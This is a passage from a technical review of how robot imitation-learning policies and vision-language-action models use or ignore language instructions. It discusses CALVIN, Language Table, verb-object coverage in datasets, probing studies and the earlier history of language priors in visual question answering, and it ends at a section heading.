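Mees, Hermann and Burgard (2022), in *What Matters in Language Conditioned Robotic Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, found the same weakness in a stronger policy, HULC. It completed an average of 2.64 tasks per chain on desk D, but 2.20 when they also gave it numerical readings of the arm's own position. They suggest the cause is causal confusion, a mistake de Haan and colleagues described in imitation learning.

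Almost all of the loss came after the first task. HULC completed the first task in 82.7 per cent of chains without the readings and 81.2 per cent with them. When it completed the first task, it went on to complete the second 78 per cent of the time without the readings, but only 69 per cent with them. One would expect this if the policy had learned to associate arm positions with tasks, because the second task starts with the arm wherever the first one ended. Leaving out the readings can reduce the problem but not eliminate it, since the arm is also visible in the images.

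HULC also depended on the instructions. Replacing its sentence encoder with others reduced the average to as little as 1.92 tasks. Many of CALVIN's instructions differ only in the colour of a block, and the earlier baseline sometimes moved the red block when asked for the blue one. Encoders worked better when tuned to place sentences with similar meanings close together.

### Where CALVIN stands now

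Later models have surpassed these early scores. The table shows the average number of tasks completed per chain on desk D, for policies trained on all four desks and for policies trained without desk D. The figures for the four later models come from *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), which introduces the last of the four.

| Policy | All four desks in training | Test desk unseen |
|---|---|---|
| MCIL baseline | 0.40 | 0.31 |
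| HULC | 3.06 | 0.67 |
| RoboFlamingo | 4.09 | 2.48 |
| GR-1 | 4.21 | 3.06 |
| MoDE | 4.39 | 4.01 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 4.80 | 4.75 |

*When One Step Is Enough* (October 2026) reported scores on the unseen desk of 4.73 out of a maximum of five for a model listed as XR-0, apparently the same one, 4.51 for FLOWER, and 4.18 for X-VLA.

HULC lost more than three quarters of its score on an unfamiliar desk, while Xiaomi-Robotics-0 lost almost nothing. A current VLA can therefore transfer what it learned on three desks to a fourth, at least when the fourth has the same kinds of blocks and controls and the camera stays in the same place.

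Scores this high also show that a policy uses its instructions. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 completed the first task in 100 per cent of chains on the unseen desk, where the arm started in a neutral position and many tasks were available. A policy that ignored the instruction could not do that. But CALVIN uses the same 34 tasks in training and testing, so a policy could score well by learning to sort instructions into 34 groups. The benchmark does not test whether a policy can carry out a task when it has been trained only on the task's parts.

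*CounterAlign* (2026) offers some further evidence that CALVIN's data already encourages a policy to use the instruction. Its method teaches a policy whether an instruction, an image and an action belong together. On CALVIN's unseen desk, the method raised π0.5's average only from 3.93 to 4.03 tasks. The paper attributes the small gain to CALVIN's larger and more varied data, with about 41,800 time steps per task compared with 6,800 in LIBERO. This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't separate the effect of having more data from the effect of recording the tasks together.

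Not every recent model does well. A policy in *RoboSeed* (2026) completed an average of 3.6 of the five tasks in a chain, and all five in 57.1 per cent of chains. Pushing blocks left or right stood out among its failures, and performance differed between the two directions. The paper recommends checking how many demonstrations of each direction the data contains and where the blocks started. Both depend on what the operators happened to do.

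### Language Table

Language Table has by far the most instructions for a single scene. Lynch and colleagues report about 198,000 distinct instructions, 119,000 of them for real recordings, all for one kind of board with the same eight blocks. Almost all the variation in tasks occurs within this scene, and the blocks' starting positions also keep changing because operators never reset the board.

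They trained a policy on these recordings with ordinary behavioural cloning and estimated that it could follow 87,000 instructions with a success rate of 93.5 per cent. The estimate comes from ten trials each of 20 instructions drawn at random from the crowdworkers' labels. Their margin of error, 3.4 percentage points, matches what 200 independent trials would give, but trials of the same instruction are not fully independent, so the true margin may be wider.

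Still, this is strong evidence that the policy used its instructions. With eight blocks always on the board, a policy that ignored the words would rarely push the right one to the right place. The instructions had appeared in training, so the test shows that the policy could apply them to new arrangements of the blocks, which it could not have done by repeating a memorised movement.

A second experiment was closer to ordinary use. People talked the robot through 20 longer goals, such as arranging the blocks in a line or sorting them by colour, with three attempts at each. They succeeded 85 per cent of the time when they could give new commands as the robot moved, and 25 per cent of the time when they had to choose all the commands in advance. On average they gave 15 commands in the first case and 6.5 in the second. The 85 per cent measures the person and the policy together, since the person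 could correct the policy's mistakes.

The Language Table policy responded to new commands in the middle of a movement, which the VLAs in *ReSteer* often failed to do. Continuous recording may be the reason, because each push starts with the arm wherever the last one left it. The arm's position therefore predicts less about the next push than in demonstrations that always start from the same place. But the robot also never holds anything, which makes changing direction easier.

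The robot can only slide a rod across the board, with each action consisting of two numbers, so it cannot grasp, lift, open or pour. Nearly all the 198,000 instructions therefore describe some kind of push, with different blocks, directions and distances. Even for this narrow skill, performance in simulation was still rising with each doubling of the training set, though by less each time. Language Table shows that imitation learning can connect words to objects and places when the data requires it, but doesn't test whether the same approach works when the verb also changes the movement.

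### Long recordings in many places

Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, tried to vary both tasks and places. They recorded about 500 hours with the AgiBot G1, a two-armed robot on wheels, in 22 environments that included homes, restaurants, supermarkets and offices. They chose useful and varied activities over repeated demonstrations of the same task. The dataset has about 7,200 recordings, which average 4.4 minutes and about 42 subtasks each.

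That is roughly 300,000 subtasks, or nearly 14,000 per environment if they are spread evenly, so many different things happen in each place. But the steps of a long activity often come in a natural order. If a robot is clearing a table and has just picked up a plate, the image strongly suggests what it will do next. The number of subtasks in a recording therefore overstates how often a policy needs the instruction. A better measure is how often operators did different things from similar starting points.

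The group used the recordings to train DreamZero, a policy that is built on a video-generation model and predicts both future camera images and the robot's actions. For comparison, they trained two VLAs, GR00T N1.6 and π0.5, on the same data. All tests used unfamiliar environments and objects, and trials could earn partial credit.

| Policy | Tasks in the training data | Tasks absent from it |
|---|---|---|
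| DreamZero | 62.2% | 39.5% |
| Best VLA with earlier robot training | 27.4% | 16.3% |
| VLAs without earlier robot training | near zero | under 1% |

The absent tasks included ironing, untying shoelaces and taking a hat off a mannequin. Ye and colleagues noticed that the VLAs previously trained on robot data often reached for an object and tried to grasp it whatever the instruction. They concluded that these models had overfitted to the most common behaviour in their training, picking things up and putting them down.

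The VLAs had trained on the same varied recordings as DreamZero but still defaulted to grasping. They may have done so because of their earlier training, or because grasping is a large part of almost any household activity. A policy that was never trained to untie a shoelace may also reach for the shoe because it has learned no more suitable action. Testing the VLAs on two familiar tasks in the same scene would show more clearly whether their actions depended on the instruction.

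Ye and colleagues also report that DreamZero generalised better from varied data than from the same number of hours of repeated tasks, which supports collecting varied data for their kind of model. They suspect that such data is harder to use for training a policy that predicts only actions, because the policy must learn from noisy recordings how the robot's actions change its surroundings. Results from a version of DreamZero trained on DROID give some evidence that the model matters as well as the data. On 20 tasks whose verbs do not occur in DROID, it succeeded in 22.5 per cent of trials, compared with 12.5 per cent for GR00T N1.6 and 7.5 per cent for π0.5. With only 40 trials per policy, the difference between the first two figures could be due to chance.

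### What it costs to record this way

Recording many tasks in one place leaves less time to record in others. CALVIN's operators spent six hours at each of four desks, while DROID's typically moved on after about 20 minutes of recorded data. At DROID's pace, CALVIN's 24 hours would have covered 72 scenes. The original play data came from a single desk, and Lynch, Khansari and colleagues left open whether a policy trained in one room could work in another. CALVIN's recent scores suggest that training in a few scenes can be enough for a policy to work in a similar new scene, but real kitchens differ from one another much more than CALVIN's desks do.

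Much play data also shows behaviour that users would rarely request. The labels that Lynch and Sermanet collected include "slightly close your hand" and "do nothing". Such recordings still teach a policy how to recover after dropping a block, and a robot that has practised doing nothing might respond better to "remain still" than the policy in *DeRail* did. But they take up training time, and when clips are chosen at random for labelling, annotators have to label them too. CALVIN's automatic labels avoid this annotation work only because a simulator tracks the position of every object.

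Some tasks occur much more often than others. Mees and colleagues point out that some tasks depend on others. For example, an operator can put a block in the drawer only after opening the drawer and picking up a block, but can press a button at any time. A policy therefore trains on the fewest examples of the tasks that need the most preparation, unless someone asks the operators to repeat them.

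Operators' habits can also bring back the correlation that play is meant to remove. If an operator nearly always closes the drawer right after opening it, an open drawer becomes a strong cue to close it, even though other tasks are possible. Lynch, Khansari and colleagues assumed that operators would not favour one object too heavily, but acknowledged that this might not hold over longer periods. Only three people supplied all of CALVIN's data, so one person's preferences could affect a third of it.

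DROID's method of having software choose the next task at random would also work during play. The software could announce a new task every few seconds and occasionally ask the operator to move the arm away first, so that neither the previous task nor the arm's position would predict the next task. Operators would lose some of the freedom that makes play quick to record, and some requested tasks would be impossible in the current state of the table. Language Table's prompts set only long-term goals, so operators still chose the order of the individual pushes.

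## Instructions that combine familiar verbs and objects in new ways

A dataset can include many tasks recorded at one table without pairing every verb with every object. For example, a robot that has learned to pick up a banana and to move a sponge may never have moved a banana, but a user will eventually ask it to. CALVIN does not test how robots handle such new combinations, because its tests use the same 34 tasks as its training data.

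### Gaps in the table of verbs and objects

One can find such gaps by counting how often each verb occurs with each object. Wanna and colleagues did this for RT-1 after annotating its instructions by hand. Many instructions are to pick up the banana, but none are to move it. "Knock" occurs mostly with cans, although a robot could also knock over a sponge standing on end. The white bowl and the paper bowl hardly appear.

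In the audited datasets, most objects occur with fewer than ten verbs, though ALFRED and Language Table have a more even spread. Some verb–object combinations are missing because a robot arm can't perform them, but other gaps look arbitrary. For example, a robot could tip over the stacks of blocks in TacoPlay, but the dataset has no instruction to do so.

Counting verbs can overstate or understate the number of actions a robot has practised with an object. If annotators write "push", "slide" and "move" for the same movement, the count is three but the robot has practised one action. In RT-1, 337 instructions take the form "move X near Y" and so share one verb, but each landmark requires a different movement. A fuller table would need another dimension for destinations, since several of the failures below involve a familiar object and a familiar destination that never occurred together.

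### When the object gives away the verb

Suppose a table holds a cup and a carrot. Operators pick up, push, tip over and rotate the cup equally often, but they only ever pick up the carrot. Knowing that an instruction is about the cup leaves log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about the verb, while knowing that it is about the carrot leaves none. A policy that maps "carrot" to a picking movement, whatever the verb, fits the recordings as well as one that uses the whole instruction, but it picks up the carrot when told to push it.

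An empty cell rules out only one verb for that object. The verb is redundant when the object's row has only one filled cell, and nearly redundant when one cell holds almost all of the row's demonstrations.

Wanna and colleagues suggest that a model trained this way may eventually ignore the command, because neural networks tend to learn simple rules. They did not test this. It is more plausible that the model would ignore only the verb, which it does not need, and still use the noun to choose between objects when several are in view.

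Scene entropy does not measure whether the object determines the verb. If four objects share a table, each has its own verb, and the four tasks are equally likely, the scene entropy is 2 bits. All of that uncertainty is about which object the instruction names, because the verb is fixed once the object is known.

### BC-Z and RT-1

Researchers tested unseen combinations of verbs and objects before VLAs existed. In *BC-Z*, Jang, Irpan and colleagues (2021) trained a policy on 100 tasks with a real robot arm and reported an average success rate of 44 per cent on 24 tasks for which it had no demonstrations.

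Brohan and colleagues then tested RT-1 on 21 new instructions whose objects and skills had all appeared in training, but in other combinations. RT-1 succeeded in 76 per cent of trials, compared with 97 per cent for trained instructions. When they trained the BC-Z design on the same data, it scored 19 per cent on the new instructions and 72 per cent on the trained ones.

RT-1's result was impressive for its time, but it may be weak evidence about the emptiest rows of the table, and the banana would have been a harder case. The data had so many "move X near Y" instructions that a new one was probably similar to many trained ones, such as those with the same object and a different landmark. A new "pick" instruction may also have been the first half of a trained "move" instruction.

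### Movements that π0 knew but did not combine

*VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (Li, 2025) tests policies on new tasks whose two halves they have already practised. For instance, π0 had learned to put the cream cheese in the bowl and to put the bowl on top of the cabinet, and the new task was to put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet. The test has 20 such tasks, ten based on LIBERO's Goal suite and ten on its Spatial suite, with ten trials per task. For every task, training had covered reaching the grasp and release locations, but never the path between them.

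π0 succeeded in nine per cent of trials, against 95 per cent or more on the original suites. To find out whether it was capable of the new tasks at all, Li intervened on its internal state. For each trained task, he ran π0 on 20 demonstrations, recorded the vectors that the network computed at the positions of the instruction's words, and averaged them into a "text latent" T. Adding T to the network while the instruction was blank raised success on the trained tasks from between 16 and 28 per cent to between 81 and 94 per cent, so T carries most of what π0 needs to know about the task.

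For a new task, Li blended the latents of two trained ones. At step i, he added

$$(1-2\alpha)\,(T_1 - T_2), \qquad \alpha = \min(i/\lambda,\, 1)$$

to the network's vectors, where λ is roughly the usual length of a task. This pushes π0 towards the first task at the start, has no effect halfway through, and pushes it towards the second task at the end.

| Policy and method | Goal-based tasks | Spatial-based tasks | All 20 |
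|---|---|---|---|
| π0, new instruction only | 2% | 16% | 9% |
| π0, old instructions switched halfway | 72% | 66% | 69% |
| π0, new instruction with blended latents | 85% | 81% | 83% |
| π0, blank instruction with blended latents | 33% | 18% | 25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, new instruction only | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| π0-FAST, new instruction only | 13% | 17% | 15% |
| UniVLA, new instruction only | 32% | 11% | 21% |

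These results rule out poor motor skills as the main reason for π0's nine per cent. π0 could carry out the parts of a new task but could not work out from the new instruction which parts to use. The second row is especially convincing because the method needs no access to the network's internals. Li gave π0 the instruction for one trained task and switched partway through to the instruction for another, and π0 usually completed the new task. But a person had to choose the two tasks and the moment to switch, and Li shortened λ by hand for one task in which the objects stood close together.

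Switching instructions did not help every model. π0-FAST succeeded in 35 per cent of trials, but UniVLA succeeded in two per cent and OpenVLA-OFT still failed every trial. These tests do not show whether UniVLA or OpenVLA-OFT could have joined the movements at all.

Even π0's successes did not depend on recognising objects. In four of the tasks, Li replaced a familiar object with another and moved the original elsewhere in view. In one, orange juice stood where the wine bottle used to be, and Li steered π0 with the latents and word vectors for the wine bottle. π0 went to the bottle's old place and picked up the juice. Across the four tasks, this worked in 85 per cent of trials. π0 seems to have associated "wine bottle" with the bottle's usual location and whatever object stood there.

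Li found a similar pattern in the Object suite, where five of the ten targets are in the centre of the scene and five are in the top-right corner. He used "pick up the cream cheese" for all the central targets and "pick up the alphabet soup" for all the corner targets. Four VLAs still picked up the target in 86 to 99 per cent of trials, although the object named in the instruction was often elsewhere in view. When he moved the targets, all four failed every time. OpenVLA-OFT's success with the two substituted instructions has a simpler explanation, since it also succeeds on this suite with no instruction.

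### Wholly new tasks and new sequences

*Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulations in Cross-task Generalization* (2025) introduces AGNOSTOS, a broader test that uses 18 simulated tasks for training, with 200 demonstrations each, and 23 others for testing. Thirteen of the test tasks share some objects or movements with the training tasks, and the other ten share neither. Each policy gets 75 trials per task.

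π0 did best among the existing models, with an average of 17.5 per cent, and OpenVLA averaged 13.6 per cent. π0 scored 21.7 per cent on the partly familiar tasks and about 12 per cent on the unfamiliar ones. Nearly all of the second figure comes from one task with a USB device, where π0 succeeded 97 per cent of the time. Its average on the other nine was under three per cent. Several much simpler policies also did very well on the USB task, so it probably needs no new skill. The partly familiar tasks varied widely too. π0 succeeded in 85 per cent of trials on a task with a fridge and none on a task with an umbrella.

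The paper's own method reached 30.1 per cent. It gives a large language model written descriptions of 18 demonstrations from the training tasks, including object positions and the main movements, and the model writes out the movements for the new task. The comparison with π0 favours this method because in simulation it receives the exact positions of the objects, while π0 has to find them in the images.

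*Frame-Level Temporal Alignment for Human-to-Robot Visual Adaptation* (2026) describes the 13 partly familiar tasks as tests of recombination. They are less controlled than Li's, because a new task can share an object or a movement with a training task and still require something the policy has not practised. A failure could come from the sentence, the object or the movement.

Instructions can also put familiar tasks in a new order. In *Temporal Representation Alignment*, Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained policies on BridgeData V2 and asked them to perform sequences such as moving a bell pepper off a towel and then sweeping the towel. The data contained steps like each of these, but not the sequence.

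The method adds two terms to the usual behavioural-cloning loss. One pulls the network's representation of the current image towards its representation of a later image from the same demonstration, and away from later images in other demonstrations. The other does the same for an instruction and the image of its completed task. The aim is to make the representation of a final goal, such as corn and sushi on a plate, also useful for the first step towards it, such as putting the corn on the plate.

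| Kind of task | With both terms | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Several similar steps in a row | 88.9% | 30.0% |
| Steps with different objects of one kind | 83.3% | 43.3% |
| Later steps that depend on earlier ones | 60.0% | 33.3% |

GRIF, one of the other methods, was the same policy without the first term. It failed every language trial in the last two groups, so the new method's gain in those groups very likely comes from linking images across time. Each task had only about five to ten trials. On single-step tasks, the new method was not significantly better than the others.

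In these tests, Myers and colleagues used verbs and objects that already occurred together and varied only which steps followed one another. A policy could therefore pass by completing each familiar step as the tabletop scene changed, without applying any verb to an object it had not already been paired with.

### Whether the named object drives the arm

A policy that goes to the wrong object may have lost the information about which object the instruction named, or it may still have that information but not act on it. *Encoded but Not in Control* tried to distinguish these cases in four policies. In each LIBERO Object scene, the researchers changed the instruction to name a different visible object but kept the verb and destination the same. All the objects had appeared in training.

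The policies moved towards the scene's original target in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials and towards the named object in 0.5 to 13.0 per cent. In six real scenes, π0.5 moved towards the named object in 10.8 per cent of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 4.2 per cent. Linear classifiers trained on these two VLAs' internal vectors identified the named object almost perfectly, both before and after the policies were fine-tuned on robot data.

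The classifiers read the vectors at the positions of the instruction's own words, which include the object's name. Their accuracy therefore shows only that the network retains the name from its input, not that it has connected "barbecue sauce" with a bottle on the table.

The same paper also replaced the nouns in the instructions with random ones. On the Goal suite, where ten tasks share a scene, π0.5 still succeeded in 81.5 per cent of trials, compared with 98.0 per cent with the original instructions and 11.7 per cent with an unrelated sentence. The image could not have identified the task, so π0.5 must have used the rest of the sentence, such as its verb, prepositions and perhaps length. This is much closer to recognising a label for the task than to finding a named object.

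In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the target in the part of the network that represents the image. They studied world action models, the same kind of policy as DreamZero. Their test had 50 simulated scenes, each with two instructions that start from an identical image but name different objects or destinations. For each scene, they trained the policy on demonstrations of one randomly chosen instruction and tested it on both.

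| Policy | Instruction with demonstrations | Other instruction | Other instruction, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternW0-Δ | 90.8% | 9.0% | 47.4% |
| LingBot-VA | 78.8% | 9.6% | 24.0% |
| OpenWAM | 99.0% | 7.6% | 54.4% |

The extra training used both instructions but supplied no actions for the second. A linear layer used the network's representation of each small image region to predict whether that region contained the object or destination named in the instruction. Ji and colleagues removed this layer before testing. The gains therefore show that a policy can reuse movements it has already learned once its image representation marks the right target more clearly.

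These results do not show that the model can follow an instruction absent from its training, because the extra training included the second instruction. A harder test on LIBERO scenes came closer to testing this by leaving some scenes out of the extra training. When the instruction conflicted with the usual task in these held-out scenes, InternW0-Δ succeeded in 67.7 per cent of trials, OpenWAM in 49.6 per cent and LingBot-VA in 27.4 per cent.

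Ji and colleagues explain the failures as a competition between the instruction and the policy's habit in that scene. They compared the network's vectors for two objects, A and B, under both instructions. The difference between the two vectors is U + I when the instruction names A and U − I when it names B, so U is the part that stays the same and I is the part that changes with the instruction. In one layer of OpenWAM, the average I had a length of 3.4 and the average U had a length of 26.1. After the extra training, the lengths were 14.1 for I and 22.9 for U.

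They also changed these quantities directly, without training. Adding 32 times I to the vectors for the named object raised OpenWAM's success on LIBERO picking tasks from 3.8 to 53.0 per cent. Shifting the habitual part from the usual object to the named one raised it to 50.8 per cent. This is strong evidence that the policy's signal for the named object was usable but too weak. The ratio of 26.1 to 3.4 exaggerates the strength of the habit, though, because U also contains the ordinary difference in appearance between the two objects.

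*Seeing Is Not Reaching* found a similar conflict inside π0.5. The researchers swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Under a strict criterion, π0.5 reached the requested object in 29 of 200 trials and usually went to the object's old position. Yet in π0.5, unlike in π0, the network's attention from the object's name followed the object. When the researchers moved a wine bottle, the share of that attention on the bottle's new position rose from 0 to 30 per cent.

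Instructions can affect π0.5's actions by two routes: indirectly, by changing the image representation that the action expert uses, or directly, as input to the action expert. Blocking the route through the image reduced the number of successful reaches from 29 to 0, while blocking the direct route increased it to 64. With the objects in their usual places, π0.5 reached the correct one in 199 of 200 trials even without the direct route, so training did not favor either route.

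The researchers then strengthened the first route and suppressed the second whenever the policy generated an action. On the Object suite with moved targets, task success rose from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent, while average success on the original LIBERO tasks fell only from 96.7 to 95.2 per cent. The method failed for objects that π0.5 could not identify by name, such as the barbecue sauce.

When an instruction named a different object in a familiar scene, π0.5 mostly went for the scene's original target in *Encoded but Not in Control*, but in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* it mostly went to where the newly named object stood during training. Li's observation that the Object suite's targets stand in only two places may explain part of this difference, because the named object's old place is often where the original target now stands. That should be true for only about half of the requests, however, so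 differences in the scenes or training runs probably matter too.

### Choosing the object and handling it

A single success rate does not distinguish between going for the wrong object and dropping the right one. All three studies of internal representations therefore report both how often the robot went for the requested object and how often it finished the task. Their definitions of these measures differ slightly, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

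| Test | Policy | Went for the requested object | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different object named, *Encoded but Not in Control* | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% |
| Named object moved, *Seeing Is Not Reaching* | π0.5 | 22.0% | 16.6% |
| Second picking instruction, Ji and colleagues | OpenWAM | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| The same, after extra training | OpenWAM | 99.6% | 71.2% |
| The same, after extra training | LingBot-VA | 88.4% | 34.8% |

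In the first three rows, a robot that went for the right object usually finished the task, so nearly all the failures came from choosing the wrong one. After the extra training, LingBot-VA usually chose correctly but completed fewer than half of those attempts. Its handling may even have got worse. On the tasks that named a new destination, the share of trials with a valid grasp fell from 95.2 to 64.4 per cent after the extra training. On the picking tasks, LingBot-VA's success rate rose from 4.8 to 34.8 per cent, while the share of trials in which the robot went for the right object rose from 10.0 to 88.4 per cent. Task success alone would therefore understate how much its choice of object improved.

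Reaching the right object is only part of understanding an instruction. On the Spatial suite with moved objects, SmolVLA first closed its gripper on the right target in 88.8 per cent of trials but completed none of the tasks. It may have dropped the bowl or taken it to the wrong place. Testers would also have to record where the robot tried to put the object to distinguish between these failures.

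Tests of a new verb would also have to record the kind of movement. If the robot closes its gripper around a carrot when asked to push it, it has found the carrot but ignored the verb. None of the three studies tests this, since their new requests mainly change an object or a destination. A useful control would be to ask the robot to perform the same action on a similar object that it has practised with. If it can push a cucumber but lifts the carrot, motor skill is unlikely to be the problem.

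### Which combinations to record

Filling every cell soon takes a lot of recording, since 20 verbs and 100 objects make 2,000 combinations. The smaller grid below has four verbs and four objects, with all four objects on the counter in every recording. D marks the cells in a diagonal pattern, L those in an L-shaped pattern, and S those in a staircase that loops back to its start.

| | Pick up | Push | Tip over | Rotate |
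|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | D, L, S | L, S | L | L |
| Bottle | L | D, S | S | |
| Can | L | | D, S | S |
| Box | L, S | | | D, S |

If operators record each marked cell equally often, the uncertainty about the task splits into uncertainty about the object and uncertainty about the verb once the object is known:

$$H(\text{task}) = H(\text{object}) + H(\text{verb} \mid \text{object})$$

| Pattern | Cells recorded | Object | Verb, given the object | Cells left for testing |
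|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 4 | 2 bits | 0 bits | 12 |
| L-shaped | 7 | 1.66 bits | 1.14 bits | 9 |
| Staircase | 8 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 8 |
| Full | 16 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |

If a dataset covers only the diagonal of the verb-object grid, where each object appears with just one verb, a policy can ignore all the verbs and still fit the data perfectly. A list of the dataset's verbs and objects would still look complete, because the diagonal includes every one of them.

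With the L-shaped pattern, a policy needs the verb only when the object is the cup. This pattern gives a higher average than the staircase because more than half of its demonstrations involve the cup. A policy could fit it with the rule "follow the verb for the cup, and otherwise pick the object up". The policy might not learn such an awkward rule, just as π0 mostly did not learn one when Xing and colleagues added a third object. This rule cannot fit the staircase pattern, because every object appears with two verbs and every verb with two objects.

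Full coverage makes the verb matter most, but a policy could still memorise 16 separate movements, and no unused cells would remain to test whether it had. Full coverage does not necessarily require more recording. Eight hundred demonstrations would give 200 per cell if they covered only the diagonal, or 50 per cell if they covered the full table. Halving the demonstrations per task lowered π0.5's score on RoboFollow by only a few points, so spreading demonstrations across more cells may be worthwhile.

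Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) compared patterns like these in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*. They varied features of the surroundings, such as object type, object position and table texture. Policies could often handle unseen combinations of these features, though on a real robot this depended on also training with an earlier dataset. They favoured a staircase pattern, in which the operator changes one feature at a time. With data collected along these lines, a real robot succeeded in 77.5 per cent of trials in new environments, compared with 2.5 per cent for data collected without deliberate variation.

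It is unclear how far this applies to verbs. The policy can usually ignore a new table texture because the correct movement stays the same, but a new verb requires a different movement for the same object.

In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train an agent in a simulated room. They taught it some verbs with only part of the set of objects, then tested those verbs on the rest. The agent generalised well to the combinations it had not been trained on. In further experiments, it generalised better when training included more objects and words, and when it saw the world from its own moving viewpoint.

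This suggests adding objects as well as filling cells. A policy can easily memorise the movements for two objects per verb, but with 50, a general way of pushing things may be easier to learn than 50 separate pushes. However, the agent learned by trial and error in simulation, and BridgeData V2 had an uneven spread of verbs despite including more than 100 objects. A direct test for imitation learning would train the same VLA on the diagonal, the staircase and the full table, with the same total number of demonstrations, and then test each policy on new pairings of the four verbs with objects from its training data. The full table leaves no pairings untrained, so it would need a fifth object recorded with just one verb.

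## The earlier case of visual question answering

Models for visual question answering (VQA) answer questions about a photograph, such as "What colour is the banana?". Many of them answered largely from the question, the reverse of the problem later found in robot policies, which neglect instructions. Between 2015 and 2020, researchers responded by rebalancing the data and changing the tests and the training objective. Two critiques in 2020 then showed that several apparent successes had little to do with using the image.

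### Answering without the image

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) introduced visual question answering in *VQA*, with 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs. They told crowdworkers to write questions that would stump a "smart robot" and could not be answered without the image. Ten other people answered each question, and a model's answer gets full marks if at least three of them gave it.

| Who answered, and from what | Accuracy |
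|---|---|
| A network, image only | 28.1% |
| A rule that always says "yes" | 29.7% |
| People, question only | 40.8% |
| A network, question only | 50.4% |
| A network, question and image | 57.8% |
| People, question and image | 83.3% |

Without the image, the network scored almost ten points higher than people. People had only common sense to rely on, whereas the network had learned which answers were frequent in this dataset and how annotators usually worded them. Adding the image raised the network's accuracy by only about seven points. In one comparison, adding it lowered accuracy on questions beginning "How many" from 43.8 to 40.3 per cent.

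*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) gives the answer frequencies behind these scores. "Tennis" was correct for 41 per cent of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" for 39 per cent of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" would be correct 87 per cent of the time. Researchers call such regularities language priors.

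The bias arose partly because workers could see the photograph while they wrote their questions, so they tended to ask about a clock tower only when there was one. The answer to questions beginning "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98 per cent of the time. A robot dataset acquires a similar bias when operators set out a carrot only when they are recording the carrot task.

The answer choices in a multiple-choice dataset can reveal the correct answer even without the question. In *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*, Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten (2016) trained a model on only the answer choices from the Visual7W dataset. It scored 52.9 per cent with four choices per question, where guessing would score 25 per cent.

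### Pairing each question with a second image

The first remedy was to collect images that change the answer to a question. *Yin and Yang* (2015) did this for yes-or-no questions about clipart scenes, adding a closely related scene with the opposite answer for nearly every one. People could make these scenes by moving the clipart, but photographs were harder to edit.

Goyal and colleagues therefore searched for a second photograph for each question. A program found the 24 photographs most similar to the original, as measured by the features of an image-recognition network. A crowdworker picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer, and ten more people then answered the question about it. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22 per cent of questions, often because the object was small or the answer nearly universal, as with the colour of bananas. In about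 nine per cent of the pairs they found, the most common answer was the same for both photographs.

The result was VQA v2, with about 1.1 million image-question pairs. Goyal and colleagues needed to make answers harder to predict from the question. Making each answer equally common across the whole dataset would not have been enough, because "Is there a clock" could still have predicted "yes". In VQA v2, the average entropy of the answers within each question type rose by 56 per cent. This measure is the counterpart of scene entropy, with the question type in place of the scene and the answer in place of the task. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer for the two photographs paired with a question, so it can get at most half of such questions right, just as a policy that ignores language can master only one of two tasks in a scene.

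They tested a question-only network and several models that also used the image, including MCB, which had won the 2016 VQA competition.

| Training data | Test data | Question only | MCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 48.2% | 60.4% |
| Original | Balanced | 41.4% | 54.2% |
| Balanced, cut to the original size | Balanced | 41.5% | 56.1% |
| Balanced, full size | Balanced | 43.0% | 59.1% |

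MCB's accuracy fell from 60.4 per cent on the unbalanced test to 54.2 per cent on the balanced one, which Goyal and colleagues take as confirmation that it had exploited language priors. But it led the question-only network by 12 to 13 points on both tests, so the image helped it about as much on each. The results after retraining on balanced data are better evidence that balancing works, because MCB's lead grew to 14.6 points with the same amount of training data and to 16.1 with the full set.

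The pairs also allowed a stricter test, which required a correct answer for both photographs. A model called HieCoAtt, trained on the original data, passed on only 13.5 per cent of pairs and gave the same answer to both photographs on 59.9 per cent. Training on balanced data changed these figures to 17.7 and 49.4 per cent. The model's overall accuracy of more than 50 per cent did not reveal that it still failed to distinguish the photographs in about half the pairs. Robot tests could be scored in the same way, by counting a scene as a success only if the policy follows two different instructions in it.

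### Changing the answers between training and testing

VQA v2 was still not perfectly balanced, and its training and test sets had similar answer frequencies, so a model could gain accuracy by learning them. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) removed that advantage by dividing the same data differently. They grouped questions by their opening words and their answer, then put each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. If "What colour is the" with the answer "white" went into the training set, the same opening with the answer "black" might appear only in the test set. They also made sure that 99 per cent of the test questions' main words occurred in the training set.

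Every model did much worse on the new version, VQA-CP v2. Accuracy fell from 43.0 to 16.0 per cent for the question-only network, from 59.7 to 36.3 for MCB, and from 52.0 to 25.0 for SAN, a widely used model that learns which parts of an image to attend to. On yes-or-no questions MCB scored 41.0 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, so it must have been relying on patterns learned in training that no longer held.

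MCB still beat the question-only network by 20 points, so it was also using the images. Relying on answer frequencies is also sensible when a photograph is unclear and the frequencies are right. VQA-CP is designed to penalise this, so a large drop in accuracy cannot show how much of a model's reliance on the question was unreasonable.

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues also built GVQA, a model that separates recognising what is in the image from deciding what kind of answer the question requires. It scored 31.3 per cent on VQA-CP v2, six points more than SAN, the model they based it on. Most of the gain came from yes-or-no questions, where it scored 58.0 per cent against SAN's 38.4. On the ordinary VQA v2 data, it scored almost four points lower than SAN.

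### Training against a question-only model

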